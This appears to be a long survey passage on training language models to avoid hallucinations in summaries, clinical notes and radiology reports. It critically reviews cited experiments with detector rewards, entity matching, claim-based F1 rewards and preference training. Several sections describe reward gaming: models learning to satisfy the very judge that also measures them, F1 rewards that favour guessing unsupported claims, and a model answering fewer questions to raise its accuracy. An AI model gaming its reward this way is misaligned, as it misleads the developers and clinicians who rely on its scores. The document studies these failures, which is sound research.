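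Developers still use this kind of reward. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) describes a model trained with a reward from HHEM, a detector that estimates whether a source entails a summary. The paper reports a hallucination rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B. But HHEM also produced the reported rate, so the figure mainly shows that the model learned to score well on HHEM. The results of Roit and colleagues show how much such a figure can differ from human judgement.

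### Matching names and numbers

A simpler check lists the names in a summary and looks for them in the source. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index*, used this approach for meeting transcripts. A standard program extracts people, organisations, places and other named entities, then matches them as strings of letters, ignoring capitals. The index (EHI) combines five factors:

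$$\text{EHI} = \frac{e^{PH} + e^{EF}}{e^{PH} + e^{EF} + e^{NH} + e^{OF} + e^{LF}}$$

$EF$ measures entities correctly taken from the source, and $PH$ measures added entities that are correct and useful. The other three lower the score: $NH$ for unsupported entities, $OF$ for concentrating on too few entities, and $LF$ for leaving out important ones.

Katwe and colleagues found that EHI settled between 0.3 and 0.6 after training, up from a range of 0.0 to about 0.55. These figures are hard to interpret. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, the formula can only give scores between 0.20 and 0.64, yet the paper reports values of 0.0 and 0.12 and states that an error-free summary scores 1. The $PH$ factor also works against faithfulness, because the researchers' later definition gives credit for an entity missing from the source if the human-written reference contains it. This rewards the model for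 copying the unsupported additions in flawed references.

Four small models submitted by Katwe's team did poorly in an outside evaluation, *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (Shinde, Besacier and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4 to grade their summaries. On project meetings, the models scored between 1.00 and 1.08 out of 5 for covering the main topics, compared with 3.67 for GPT-4's own summaries. Their summaries averaged between 36 and 78 words, while the human-written minutes averaged 429. They did better on sessions of the European Parliament, where the best scored 2.96. GPT-4's grades agreed poorly with human ones, and without scores for the same models before training, it is unclear how much of the weakness came from the reward.

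Entity matching also raises false alarms. For *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation* (2023), Akani, Favre and colleagues had annotators examine entities that appeared in model-written news summaries but not in the articles. The annotators could infer 29% of these entities from the article. A reward based on exact matches would penalise these reasonable inferences along with invented entities.

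The method ignores how the entities relate to one another, so a summary that reverses who bought whom would pass. It can also miss wrong figures. *CHI* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026), by the same researchers, adds separate checks for relations and quantities. Across 16 summarisation systems, the combined index correlated better with human scores than EHI did (0.66 against 0.58). The researchers tested it as a measure, not as a reward. Its quantity check accepts differences of up to 5% to allow for rounding, so it would accept an age of 60 for the 58-year-old patient with the cough.

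### One wrong dose

Another approach is to split a text into single claims and check each one against the source. To compare this with the other checks, suppose the cough note reads "Hypertension, on ramipril 10 mg daily", but the patient said 5 mg.

A check that only matches names would accept the sentence, because "ramipril" appears in the transcript. Adding a quantity check should catch the error, since 10 is well outside the 5% tolerance. But the quantity check could still miss the error if the doctor had mentioned 10 mg as a possible next step. CHI links each figure to a nearby phrase, but uses that link only to choose between several matching numbers.

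An entailment classifier should reject the sentence because the transcript contradicts it, but it may not. The classifier that Roit and colleagues used accepted invented details even in one-sentence summaries. A classifier that judges the whole note at once also doesn't show which part is wrong.

Claim checking would separate the sentence into three statements: the patient has hypertension, she takes ramipril, and her dose is 10 mg a day. It should reject only the third. It could still miss the error if the first step drops the dose or the checker compares the claim with the wrong part of the transcript. The method also takes more computation, because it extracts the claims in one step and checks them in further steps, while an entailment classifier processes the source and summary once.

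### Detectors that learn from invented errors

The quality of all these rewards depends on the model doing the checking. Human-labelled hallucinations are scarce, so developers often train detectors on artificial ones. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a small language model train each other using GRPO. One copy wrote hallucinated answers to questions about documents, and the other learned to detect them.

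The detector gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. To score the writer, the researchers run the detector ten times on each answer. If it catches the hallucination three times, the writer gets 0.7. If it never does, the writer gets nothing, because the example is too hard to learn from. The writer also gets a reward only if its answer leaves out the known correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the documents. Without this requirement, the writer learned to get rewards by giving accurate answers, which the detector correctly did not flag.

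After three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter detector almost matched GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, on a benchmark covering three tasks (74.3 against 74.5 on F1, which combines precision and recall). It did less well on summaries. It flagged only 63.7% of those that contained hallucinations, compared with 79.9% for GPT-4o, though a larger share of the summaries it flagged did contain them (78.8% against 70.0%). Used as a yes-or-no reward, it would give the full reward to about 36 of every 100 hallucinated summaries. The artificial examples came only from question answering, which may partly explain the weaker results on summaries. Yang and colleagues did not use their detector to train a summariser.

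Their experiment also suggests that, in general, a fixed supply of artificial errors can stop helping a detector and start harming it. When they kept the writer fixed, a 4-billion-parameter detector scored 83.3 on a second benchmark after one round but 73.6 after the next. With a writer that kept learning, the score rose from 83.8 to 84.4.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to find passages that may be hallucinated and to score possible changes to them. The scoring uses the original model's activations rather than those of the model being trained, so training can't alter what the probes read. The experiments used general-knowledge questions rather than summaries of a supplied document.

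### How precisely the reward can point

Even an accurate verdict does little to improve a model if training can't link it to the words that caused it. Roit and colleagues gave one reward at the end of each summary and relied on reinforcement learning to attribute it to particular words. That attribution is manageable for a single sentence but much harder for a note with twenty statements.

For preference pairs, developers can give more weight to the words that changed. Yu and colleagues replaced the log-probability in DPO with a weighted average:

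$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \in U} \log p_t + \gamma \sum_{t \in C} \log p_t\Big], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma |C|$$

$U$ contains the unchanged tokens, $C$ contains the corrected ones, and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given the source and the tokens before it. With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 5$, three corrected tokens in a 60-token answer make up 21% of the total weight instead of 5%. The hallucination rate was only slightly lower than with ordinary DPO, 55.5% instead of 57.5%, a difference of about three of the 146 test answers.

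In reinforcement learning, the reward itself can go to particular words. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, did this with a method called RLFH. The model splits its own answer into sentences and then into factual statements. It compares each statement with retrieved Wikipedia passages and labels it correct, wrong or unverifiable, with separate labels for correct and wrong statements that the answer hedges. It also rates how informative the statement is, from 1 to 5. The reward for truthfulness is

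$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(k_{\text{truth}})\, |g(k_{\text{info}})|$$

where $k_{\text{truth}}$ is the label and $k_{\text{info}}$ the rating. The function $f$ is positive for correct statements and negative for false or unverifiable ones, $g$ turns the rating into a number, and $\alpha$ here sets the overall weight of truthfulness. A program then finds the words in the answer that match the statement and places the reward on the last of them. A second reward, for informative sentences, discourages the model from refusing to answer or writing very little.

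In the faulty dose example, the method might give +3 to "Hypertension" and −5 to "daily", the last word of the wrong statement (the numbers are invented). A single score for the sentence would be −2, which would also penalize the correct diagnosis. PPO uses its second network to pass some of each reward back to earlier words.

Wen, Lou and colleagues compared three ways of placing the same feedback. The table shows the average share of correct statements across three sets of questions.

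| Reward placed on | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No RLFH training | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| Whole response | 0.651 | 0.647 |
| Each sentence | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| Each statement | 0.668 | 0.686 |

Finer reward placement helped both models, but Qwen also became more cautious. With statement-level rewards, it answered 59% of requests for biographies, down from 73%. Its answers contained fewer wrong statements on average (15.5, down from 23.1), but also fewer correct ones (17.5, down from 20.9). Some of the gain may therefore come from skipping harder questions. RLFH also checks answers against Wikipedia, so it rewards factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to a supplied document. A clinical version would need to check each statement against the patient's record or the consultation recording.

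## How well has the training worked on clinical notes?

In several small experiments, training reduced unsupported statements in clinical summaries. In others it mainly made the notes more complete. Most of the researchers measured the result with an automatic judge, and only a few had clinicians check the notes.

An early attempt, *Aligning Factual Consistency for Clinical Studies Summarization through Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Cohan and Gerstein, 2023), trained a model to write the conclusion of a clinical trial from the rest of its abstract. The researchers first compared several automatic metrics with human ratings of factual consistency, then used the ones that agreed best as rewards. The human rating of the model's conclusions rose from 6.3 to as much as 7.3 out of 10. But the metric scores barely changed (one went from 3.835 to 3.849), so it is unclear what the raters were responding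 to. Tang and colleagues question whether gains that small reflect better factuality.

### Learning from corrected drafts

Seethakantha and colleagues worked on discharge instructions, which explain a hospital stay to the patient, using records from the Boston database MIMIC-IV.

Their model writes a first draft, and a detector tags passages that the source may not support. The model then receives the source and the tagged draft, and is instructed to correct or remove anything unsupported. This repeats until the detector finds nothing more to tag or the process reaches a fixed limit. In the cough note, the detector might tag "Non-smoker" and "Chest clear", and the model would delete both.

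The researchers call this procedure HDSR, for hallucination detection-guided self-refinement. Developers can use it without training, but then every summary needs several extra passes. The preference-learning version, HDSR-PL, uses DPO to train the model on revisions paired with their first drafts, so that it learns to write something like the revision on the first attempt.

They tried two detectors. MedCat links medical terms to standard vocabularies and flags concepts in the summary that the source lacks. The other, which they call MedAlign, is a language model whose prompt describes the types of error to look for.

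Two clinicians independently marked hallucinations in summaries from the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, without knowing which method had produced each summary, and then settled their disagreements. Clinicians also rated the summaries from 1 to 5. The consistency rating depends on the hallucinations they found, and the relevance rating depends on how many key facts the summary includes.

| Method | Hallucinations | Unsupported | Contradicted | Consistency | Relevance |
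|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 29 | 21 | 8 | 4.08 | 3.23 |
| SFT on clinicians' texts | 57 | 50 | 7 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 29 | 2 | 3.85 | 4.20 |
| Revision with MedCat | 25 | 24 | 1 | 4.08 | 4.13 |
| Revision with MedAlign | 22 | 17 | 5 | 4.13 | 3.95 |
| Preference training on MedCat revisions | 15 | 7 | 8 | 4.40 | 3.90 |

Preference training roughly halved the number of hallucinations. The whole improvement came from unsupported statements, which fell from 21 to 7. Contradicted facts stayed at 8 and made up more than half of the remaining errors. Such a model would be less likely to write "Non-smoker" when smoking was never discussed, but just as likely to write "Denies breathlessness" when the patient reported it.

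The higher relevance score suggests that the model did not avoid errors simply by writing less. The revision prompt probably helped, because it also included an instruction to add any important symptoms, procedures or medications missing from the draft, so the preferred summaries would tend to be more complete as well as more faithful.

GPT-5, with prompting alone, produced 36 hallucinations, more than the untrained Llama model. It isn't necessarily less reliable per statement, since its summaries also scored higher for relevance (4.08) and a raw count tends to rise with the number of facts in a summary.

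### How firm are these counts?

The paper doesn't state how many summaries the clinicians judged. The test set comes from Hegselmann and colleagues, who built it from 20 hospital stays, so each count probably covers 20 summaries. The quality scores fit this, because each is a multiple of 0.025 before rounding, as an average of 40 ratings would be. If so, preference training reduced the average number of hallucinations per summary from 1.45 to 0.75.

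If training had no effect and each error were independent, a gap as wide as 29 to 15 would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Errors tend to cluster in particular summaries, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Annotators also disagree about what to mark. When Hegselmann and colleagues developed the annotation protocol, only 59% of the errors in their final record for model-written summaries had been found independently by both annotators.

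Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Hegselmann and colleagues counted 9 hallucinations in 20 summaries that GPT-4 wrote without being given examples. Seethakantha and colleagues counted 36 in summaries by the newer GPT-5, apparently of the same hospital stays. Differences between the annotators may explain much of that gap.

Results for the smaller models were mixed. Preference training reduced hallucinations from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B, a drop that could easily be due to chance. A single clinician annotated these summaries, and a language model rated their quality in place of humans. Gemma had as few hallucinations before preference training as the larger Llama model had after it, so choosing a different model might have helped as much as the training did.

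### What did the detector contribute?

Summaries revised without a detector contained slightly more hallucinations than the first drafts, so revision required some outside help in finding errors. But MedCat seems far too inaccurate for this. Hegselmann and colleagues tested a MedCat-based detector on 100 model-written summaries and found that only 3.4% of the passages it flagged were hallucinations. It caught about a fifth of all the hallucinations. With a prompt similar to the MedAlign one, GPT-4 was more accurate, as 14.7% of the passages it flagged were hallucinations, but it caught slightly fewer of them overall.

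A poor detector may still be useful because the revision prompt instructs the model to keep a tagged passage if the source supports it, so a false alarm does little more than trigger a second check. The prompt also instructs the model to prefer the source's exact terms and values, so preference training may have taught the model to stay closer to the source's wording, regardless of what the detector flagged. The researchers could have tested this by training a model on revisions made without a detector, but they report no such comparison.

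The results also don't show how the training reduced the model's errors. Revision with MedCat removed nearly all the contradictions but did not reduce the total number of unsupported statements. The model trained on MedCat revisions made far fewer unsupported statements but as many contradictions as before. If DPO had simply taught the model to reproduce the revisions, both kinds of error should have changed as they did during revision. The counts are small, however, so the reversal may be due to chance.

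### Rewarding supported claims

In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025), Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues at Oracle Health used reinforcement learning instead of fixed pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write SOAP notes, a standard format with four sections: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment and plan. They used 1,000 dialogues from a collection of synthetic doctor-patient conversations and kept a fifth of them for testing.

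The reward comes from DocLens, a method that compares texts claim by claim. Before training, GPT-4o reads each dialogue and lists the separate facts in it, such as "the patient takes ramipril". The researchers store these lists and reuse them. During training, the model writes three notes for each dialogue, and GPT-4o splits each note into claims in the same way. It then checks which of the note's claims the dialogue supports, and which of the dialogue's claims the note contains. The first share is claim precision, $P$, and the second is claim recall, $R$. The reward is

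$$r = 10 \times \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The fraction is the F1 score, which stays close to the lower of the two values, so a note can't score well if it is accurate but nearly empty, or if it covers everything but also invents content. In some runs, the researchers added a gate that set the reward to zero if F1 was below 0.6.

Unlike standard GRPO, this version does not divide the advantages by the standard deviation, and the objective in the paper has no KL penalty. Suppose the cough consultation contains ten claims and the model writes three drafts:

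| Draft | $P$ | $R$ | Reward | Advantage | Reward with gate | Advantage with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 8 claims, 7 supported | 0.875 | 0.70 | 7.78 | 1.11 | 7.78 | 2.96 |
| B: 8 claims, 5 supported | 0.625 | 0.50 | 5.56 | −1.11 | 0 | −4.81 |
| C: 5 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.50 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 | 1.85 |

The gate greatly increases the penalty for the worst draft and pushes the model towards the other two. Draft A scores higher than draft C with or without the gate, even though A, unlike C, contains invented content.

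The F1 formula can even reward guessing. If each supported claim in the note matches one claim from the dialogue, adding another claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.78, that threshold is 39%, so if there is a 50% chance that the patient mentioned a symptom, a model would score higher on average by including it than by leaving it out.

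Precision still rose in practice. The researchers tested the model on the remaining synthetic dialogues and on ACI-Bench, a separate set of consultations written by people with medical expertise.

| Test set | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic dialogues | None | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
| Synthetic dialogues | GRPO, 3 epochs | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| Synthetic dialogues | GRPO with gate, 2 epochs | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.780 |
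| ACI-Bench | None | 0.886 | 0.652 | 0.753 |
| ACI-Bench | GRPO, 3 epochs | 0.908 | 0.697 | 0.788 |
| ACI-Bench | GRPO with gate, 2 epochs | 0.896 | 0.696 | 0.782 |

On the synthetic dialogues, the share of unsupported claims fell from 15.6% to 10.1%, a reduction of about a third. On ACI-Bench it fell from 11.4% to 9.2%. The trained model still left out nearly a third of the claims in the dialogues on both datasets, although some of these may have been details a good note should omit.

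Jhaveri and colleagues say the gate let the model reach almost the same scores one epoch sooner. Their tables don't give the ungated version's scores after two epochs, so it might have done as well by then.

A more serious problem is that the claim score was both the training reward and the main test measure, so the model may partly have learned to phrase its notes in ways that GPT-4o accepts. Its instructions stated that the note would be measured by an F1 score and that the goal was to maximise it. They also included a request for "guideline-aligned decision support", which could encourage the model to add recommendations that the doctor never made.

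The researchers also asked GPT-5 to compare notes from before and after training on ACI-Bench. It preferred the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, and it listed fewer hallucinations and omissions in them. But it was almost evenly split on which notes were more factual, although the paper's abstract lists factuality among the improvements. The prompt also labelled one note "base" and the other "GRPO", so GPT-5 could tell which was which. The researchers don't report having clinicians review the notes.

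### The same reward on Thai consultations

A second team has since tried a version of this reward on real consultations. In *ASCRIBE*, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-4-E4B on 300 outpatient visits in Thailand. The model is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. They tested it on 50 more visits from the same collection and on 44 from a different clinic. The table gives the share of the note's statements that the transcript supports and the share of the transcript's facts that the note covers. All three versions used the same prompt.

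| Training | Supported, same collection | Covered, same collection | Supported, other clinic | Covered, other clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 38.4% | 87.7% | 42.5% |
| SFT | 75.1% | 46.6% | 83.9% | 50.6% |
| GRPO with the Oracle-style reward | 83.5% | 61.4% | 86.9% | 63.7% |

Training with the reward raised coverage by more than 20 points on both test sets but slightly lowered the share of supported statements. One likely reason is that the model covered so little before training that it could gain far more reward by adding facts than by removing its few unsupported statements.

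Kalavantavanich and colleagues then changed both the prompt and the reward. Before writing the note, the model lists the facts in the transcript, with a short supporting passage for each, and rates their importance to the patient's care. Further rewards score this list as well as the note. The share of supported statements reached 87.1% on the first test set and 89.4% on the second. But the untrained model scored 87.0% on both with the same prompt, so training on the real visits again had little effect on hallucination. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, reached 98.3% on the second set with this prompt and no extra training.

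The top three importance ratings are for facts that affect diagnosis or treatment, or that medical standards require, such as drug allergies. After training with the Oracle-style reward, the notes included only 70% to 72% of these facts, which means many of the omitted facts belonged in the note.

All these results came from accurate, human-made transcripts. When the researchers switched to machine transcripts at the second clinic, the share of supported statements under the Oracle-style reward fell from 87–88% to between 65% and 70%. The drop was generally larger for the models trained with GRPO than for the large untrained ones.

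As in the Oracle Health experiment, the test measures were also training rewards, which the researchers acknowledge. They had compared the automatic judges with only one physician's judgements, on a small number of visits.

Some rewards for clinical notes don't check the note against the source. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a model trained on a competition's official score, which compares the medical concepts in the model's note with those in a reference note. Like the entity index of Katwe and colleagues, that score can reward a model for copying unsupported facts from the reference.

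### Clinicians' preferences and edits

In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-13B further on hospital text, then used SFT, followed by DPO with notes from Google's Gemini Pro as the preferred outputs. Physicians then compared notes the model had written for 147 ACI-Bench dialogues, and the researchers ran two more rounds of DPO using the physicians' preferences.

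The three physician reviewers reported that hallucinations and inaccurate information were the most common problems in the first batch of notes. After one round of DPO, two of the three saw fewer hallucinations. This is encouraging, but it is an impression, and the researchers do not give error counts from before and after the training.

In a blinded study of 40 dialogues, three physicians rated the finished model's notes alongside notes by other physicians and by Gemini Pro. In 90.4% of the ratings, the model's notes were acceptable or better for accuracy, completeness and readiness for real use. Gemini Pro scored highest on all three. The study did not include the model from before it was trained on physicians' preferences, so it can't show how much that training contributed.

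The researchers stopped after two rounds because collecting comparisons takes a lot of physicians' time. Commercial AI scribes already collect feedback with less extra work, because clinicians edit the drafts before signing them. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined such edits in 30,000 consultations recorded with a commercial scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input does not support. For example, a clinician may add a recent test result or something the patient mentioned after the recording stopped. The edit improves the note, but training on it carries the same risk as training on flawed references.

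The researchers, most of whom are affiliated with the scribe company Abridge, simulated edits because real ones are confidential. Three small models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the summary that the patient's doctor had written. Fine-tuning on the edited versions brought the models' summaries closer to the doctors' but made them less faithful to the records. An automatic judge scored accuracy on a five-point scale, and Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 2.92 to 1.95 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 3.39 to 1.94.

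The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to find the unsupported edits and undo them before training. This largely prevented the damage, even though GPT-5.5's verdicts matched clinicians' verdicts only about 78% of the time. The models still learned to write fuller summaries. The average length of Qwen's summaries doubled, from 109 words to 220.

Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. For eight of the stays, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all the edits. A model trained only on the supported edits did at least as well as the original for nine of the ten.

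Jeong and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, but preference training would face the same problem if it treated every edited note as the preferred version. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem with image descriptions because their annotators saw the same image as the model, whereas the person correcting a hospital note nearly always knows more than the model does.

### Does fine-tuning always add hallucinations?

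Flawed references explain why SFT nearly doubled the hallucinations in the discharge instructions, and the simulated edits caused harm in the same way. The Thai results need a different explanation. SFT lowered the share of supported statements by almost ten points on the first test set, but the reference notes are unlikely to contain much private knowledge, because Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted them from the transcripts alone and GPT-5.4 refined them. The small model may instead have learned to write notes as full as those of the larger models without being as good at finding the facts to fill them.

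SFT can also reduce unsupported claims. Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues (2026), in *JYVA at BeTraC*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to write SOAP notes directly from audio, and the share of unsupported claims fell from 9.4% to 1.3%. Their automatic check accepts a claim that appears in either the dialogue or the reference note, so it would miss facts that the model had learned to add from the references. But the rate of unsupported numbers, such as invented blood pressure readings, also fell, from 60% to 15.5%.

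The starting model probably accounts for much of the difference. Before fine-tuning, the audio model put fewer than half of its notes in the correct format when its text generation was unrestricted, so it had a lot to learn from examples. Llama-3.1-8B could already write a reasonable summary from a prompt, and imitating clinicians mostly taught it to add details. Jhaveri and colleagues avoided that risk by skipping SFT and applying their reward directly to a model that could already write SOAP notes.

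## Can it remove one kind of false statement from radiology reports?

A model given a single chest X-ray may write that the fluid around a lung "has increased" or that the heart is "stable", although it has no earlier scan to compare with. These statements make a good test for preference training because every such comparison is unsupported, and a program can find most of them by searching for words such as "unchanged".

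### Where the habit comes from

Radiologists often compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones and report what has changed. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that over 76% of the training reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, refer to previous examinations. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains that these comparisons are appropriate for a radiologist, but a model trained on the reports without the earlier scans learns to copy the wording. The doctor-written discharge instructions also had this flaw.

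Li and colleagues warn that a false report of stability can delay treatment, while a false report of worsening can lead to unnecessary procedures. A guess that happens to be correct may still be of little use. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* that "cardiac size is unchanged" doesn't tell the reader whether the heart is enlarged.

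One remedy is to clean the training data. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, 2022) tested two ways of doing this, using GPT-3 to rewrite the reports and using a smaller model to delete words that referred to earlier examinations. This approach required retraining an existing report generator on the cleaned reports. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether DPO could correct a model that had already learned to refer to non-existent earlier examinations.

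### Pairs that differ in one respect

The researchers first trained a model on MIMIC-CXR by combining an image encoder with Llama 2 7B. They then selected 20,000 training reports containing the letters "compar", as in "compared", and had GPT-4 edit them line by line. GPT-4 copied lines that made no comparison. If a line made a comparison but also described the current scan, GPT-4 kept only the description, so "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". It deleted lines that gave no clear information about the current scan, such as "Cardiac size is unchanged".

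After discarding unusable results, the researchers had 19,806 pairs, each with the edited report labeled as preferred and the original as rejected. Radiologists helped compile the keywords and examples for GPT-4's instructions, but nobody had to compare reports by hand.

GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the lines that mentioned earlier scans. A word search found 58,512 such lines in the original reports and 23,169 in the edited ones. GPT-4 overlooked some comparisons and only partly removed others, leaving "increased opacity" in one rewritten line. Some of the preferred reports therefore still contained the comparisons that the training was meant to remove.

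### How much should the other lines count?

In the standard DPO loss, every word of the rejected report counts against it, including accurate lines that have nothing to do with earlier scans. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried a weighted version, which replaces each log-probability in the loss with

$$f(\pi, y, x) = \sum_{i \in A} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in U} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

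Here $y_i$ is a line of the report, $A$ is the set of lines affected by the editing, and $U$ is the set of unaffected lines. The weight $\gamma$ ranges from 0, which ignores the unaffected lines, to 1, which gives standard DPO. Yu and colleagues used a similar weighting for image descriptions, but their $\gamma$ increased the weight of the corrected words.

Consider an invented pair of two-line reports:

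- **Rejected:** The left effusion has increased. There is no pneumothorax.
- **Preferred:** There is a left effusion. There is no pneumothorax.

An effusion is fluid around the lung, and a pneumothorax is air around it. The two reports differ only in their first line. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred first line by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. The second line's log-probability has also risen by 0.5 in the preferred report and fallen by 1 in the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (5 + 1.5\gamma)$, which is 0.65 for $\gamma = 1$, 0.575 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.5 for $\gamma = 0$.

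With standard DPO, the model can therefore reduce its loss partly by lowering the probability of "There is no pneumothorax" after the rejected first line, even though the statement is correct. With $\gamma = 0$, this no longer reduces the loss. The weighting matters only for lines that follow an edit, because an opening shared by both reports cancels out of the loss whatever its weight.

### Fewer invented comparisons

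Banerjee and colleagues tested the models on 1,383 studies, each consisting of one patient's X-ray examination and its report. They counted lines containing any of 43 word fragments associated with earlier scans. Radiologists or radiology trainees also reviewed each model's reports for 33 of the studies, without knowing which model had written them. These reviewers counted references to earlier scans and judged whether each report contained an error likely to affect the patient's care.

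| Training | Lines mentioning earlier scans, per report (word search) | The same, according to experts | Reports with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.34 | 0.97 | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| SFT on the edited reports | 1.28 | 0.97 | 20 of 33 (61%) |
| DPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.42 | 0.52 | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 0.30 | 28 of 33 (85%) |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.39 | 0.39 | 23 of 33 (70%) |

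All three versions of DPO greatly reduced mentions of earlier scans. The word search used to count them is crude, since one of the fragments it looks for is "lower", which also appears in "lower lobe". But its count matched the experts' for 135 of the 165 reports they reviewed, and the experts also found large reductions. About a fifth of the best version's reports still mentioned an earlier scan, down from about half before DPO.

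SFT on the edited reports made almost no difference, possibly because many mentions of earlier scans remained in them. Banerjee and colleagues counted 23,169 lines with such mentions in the 19,806 edited reports, an average of 1.17 per report, so a model that imitated the reports well would end up close to the 1.28 that SFT produced. They conclude that better data alone cannot stop a model from mentioning earlier scans and that the DPO loss is necessary, but their experiment doesn't show what SFT would do with properly cleaned reports.

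The same figures make the DPO result more impressive. The rejected reports averaged 2.95 such lines, and DPO trained the model on the difference between the rejected and preferred versions. This brought the model's rate well below that of the preferred reports, which imitating those reports could not be expected to do. Preference pairs can therefore be useful even when the preferred text is faulty, provided it has clearly fewer of the targeted faults than the rejected text.

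### What happened to accuracy?

The setting that removed the most references, $\gamma = 0.5$, also had the most reports with clinically significant errors. The increase from 21 to 28 in 33 studies is weak evidence by itself, because it could be due to chance.

The automatic measures partly support the experts' finding. RadGraph-F1, which compares the clinical terms and relations in a report with those in a radiologist's reference report, fell from 0.201 to 0.175 at this setting, a statistically significant drop. It also fell against the versions of the references edited by GPT-4, from 0.192 to 0.176. RadCliQ, a combined score designed to reflect radiologists' judgement, became slightly worse against the original references and slightly better against the edited ones, but neither change was significant. The model probably did become less accurate, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

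The cause is also unclear. If giving less weight to unaffected lines were harmful, $\gamma = 0$ should have scored worst, but it scored better than $\gamma = 0.5$ on both RadGraph-F1 and the expert review. The choice of checkpoint may have contributed. The researchers saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one with the best average rank for RadCliQ and for avoiding references to earlier scans. At $\gamma = 0.5$, this may have favoured a version that avoided more of those references but was less accurate.

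The review *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as preventing invented comparisons "while maintaining clinical accuracy". This fits standard DPO, which left the number of reports with significant errors unchanged at 21, but not the version that reduced invented comparisons the most. Accuracy was poor both before and after standard DPO, with significant errors in nearly two-thirds of the reports.

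SFT had by far the best automatic accuracy scores. Its RadCliQ score against the edited references was 1.00, compared with 1.38 before training and 1.28 for standard DPO (lower is better). Using SFT first and then DPO might have combined the benefits of both, but Banerjee and colleagues did not try this.

### Rewards for matching the radiologist

Many later studies train models to match the radiologist's whole report rather than to avoid one chosen fault. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a model write four reports for each X-ray and used an automatic measure to compare them with the radiologist's. They then paired the highest-scoring report, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring report, as the rejected one. DPO on pairs chosen with a measure called GREEN raised the average score on CheXbert, a separate test of whether the two reports mention the same conditions,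 from 47.9 to 51.4. Using pairs chosen with a general measure of text similarity raised it to 53.7.

Better agreement on conditions doesn't necessarily mean fewer invented comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, a newer model missed fluid around both lungs before DPO and reported it correctly afterwards, but it described something as "stable" once before training and twice after. One example can't establish a trend, but the reward gives a reason to expect one. The instructions used to create training data for *GREEN* (2024) treat both mentioning a comparison that the reference lacks and omitting a change from an earlier scan as errors. If the radiologist saw that earlier scan and the model did not, the model can sometimes score higher by guessing what changed.

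Zhao, Xia and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation*, used a reward with two levels. The first, $R_{\text{dis}}$, is an F1 score for how well the generated report agrees with the reference on 14 diagnostic labels. For the second, $R_{\text{sen}}$, GPT-3.5 rates how closely the generated text matches the reference in meaning and writing style, from 0 to 1. The combined reward is

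$$R = (1-\alpha)R_{\text{dis}} + \alpha R_{\text{sen}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.4$, so the diagnostic labels count for 60%. The model also receives relevant sentences retrieved from a collection of 100,000 medical statements. On MIMIC-CXR, the rewards alone raised the F1 score for diagnostic labels from 0.153 to 0.282. With retrieval as well, it reached 0.415.

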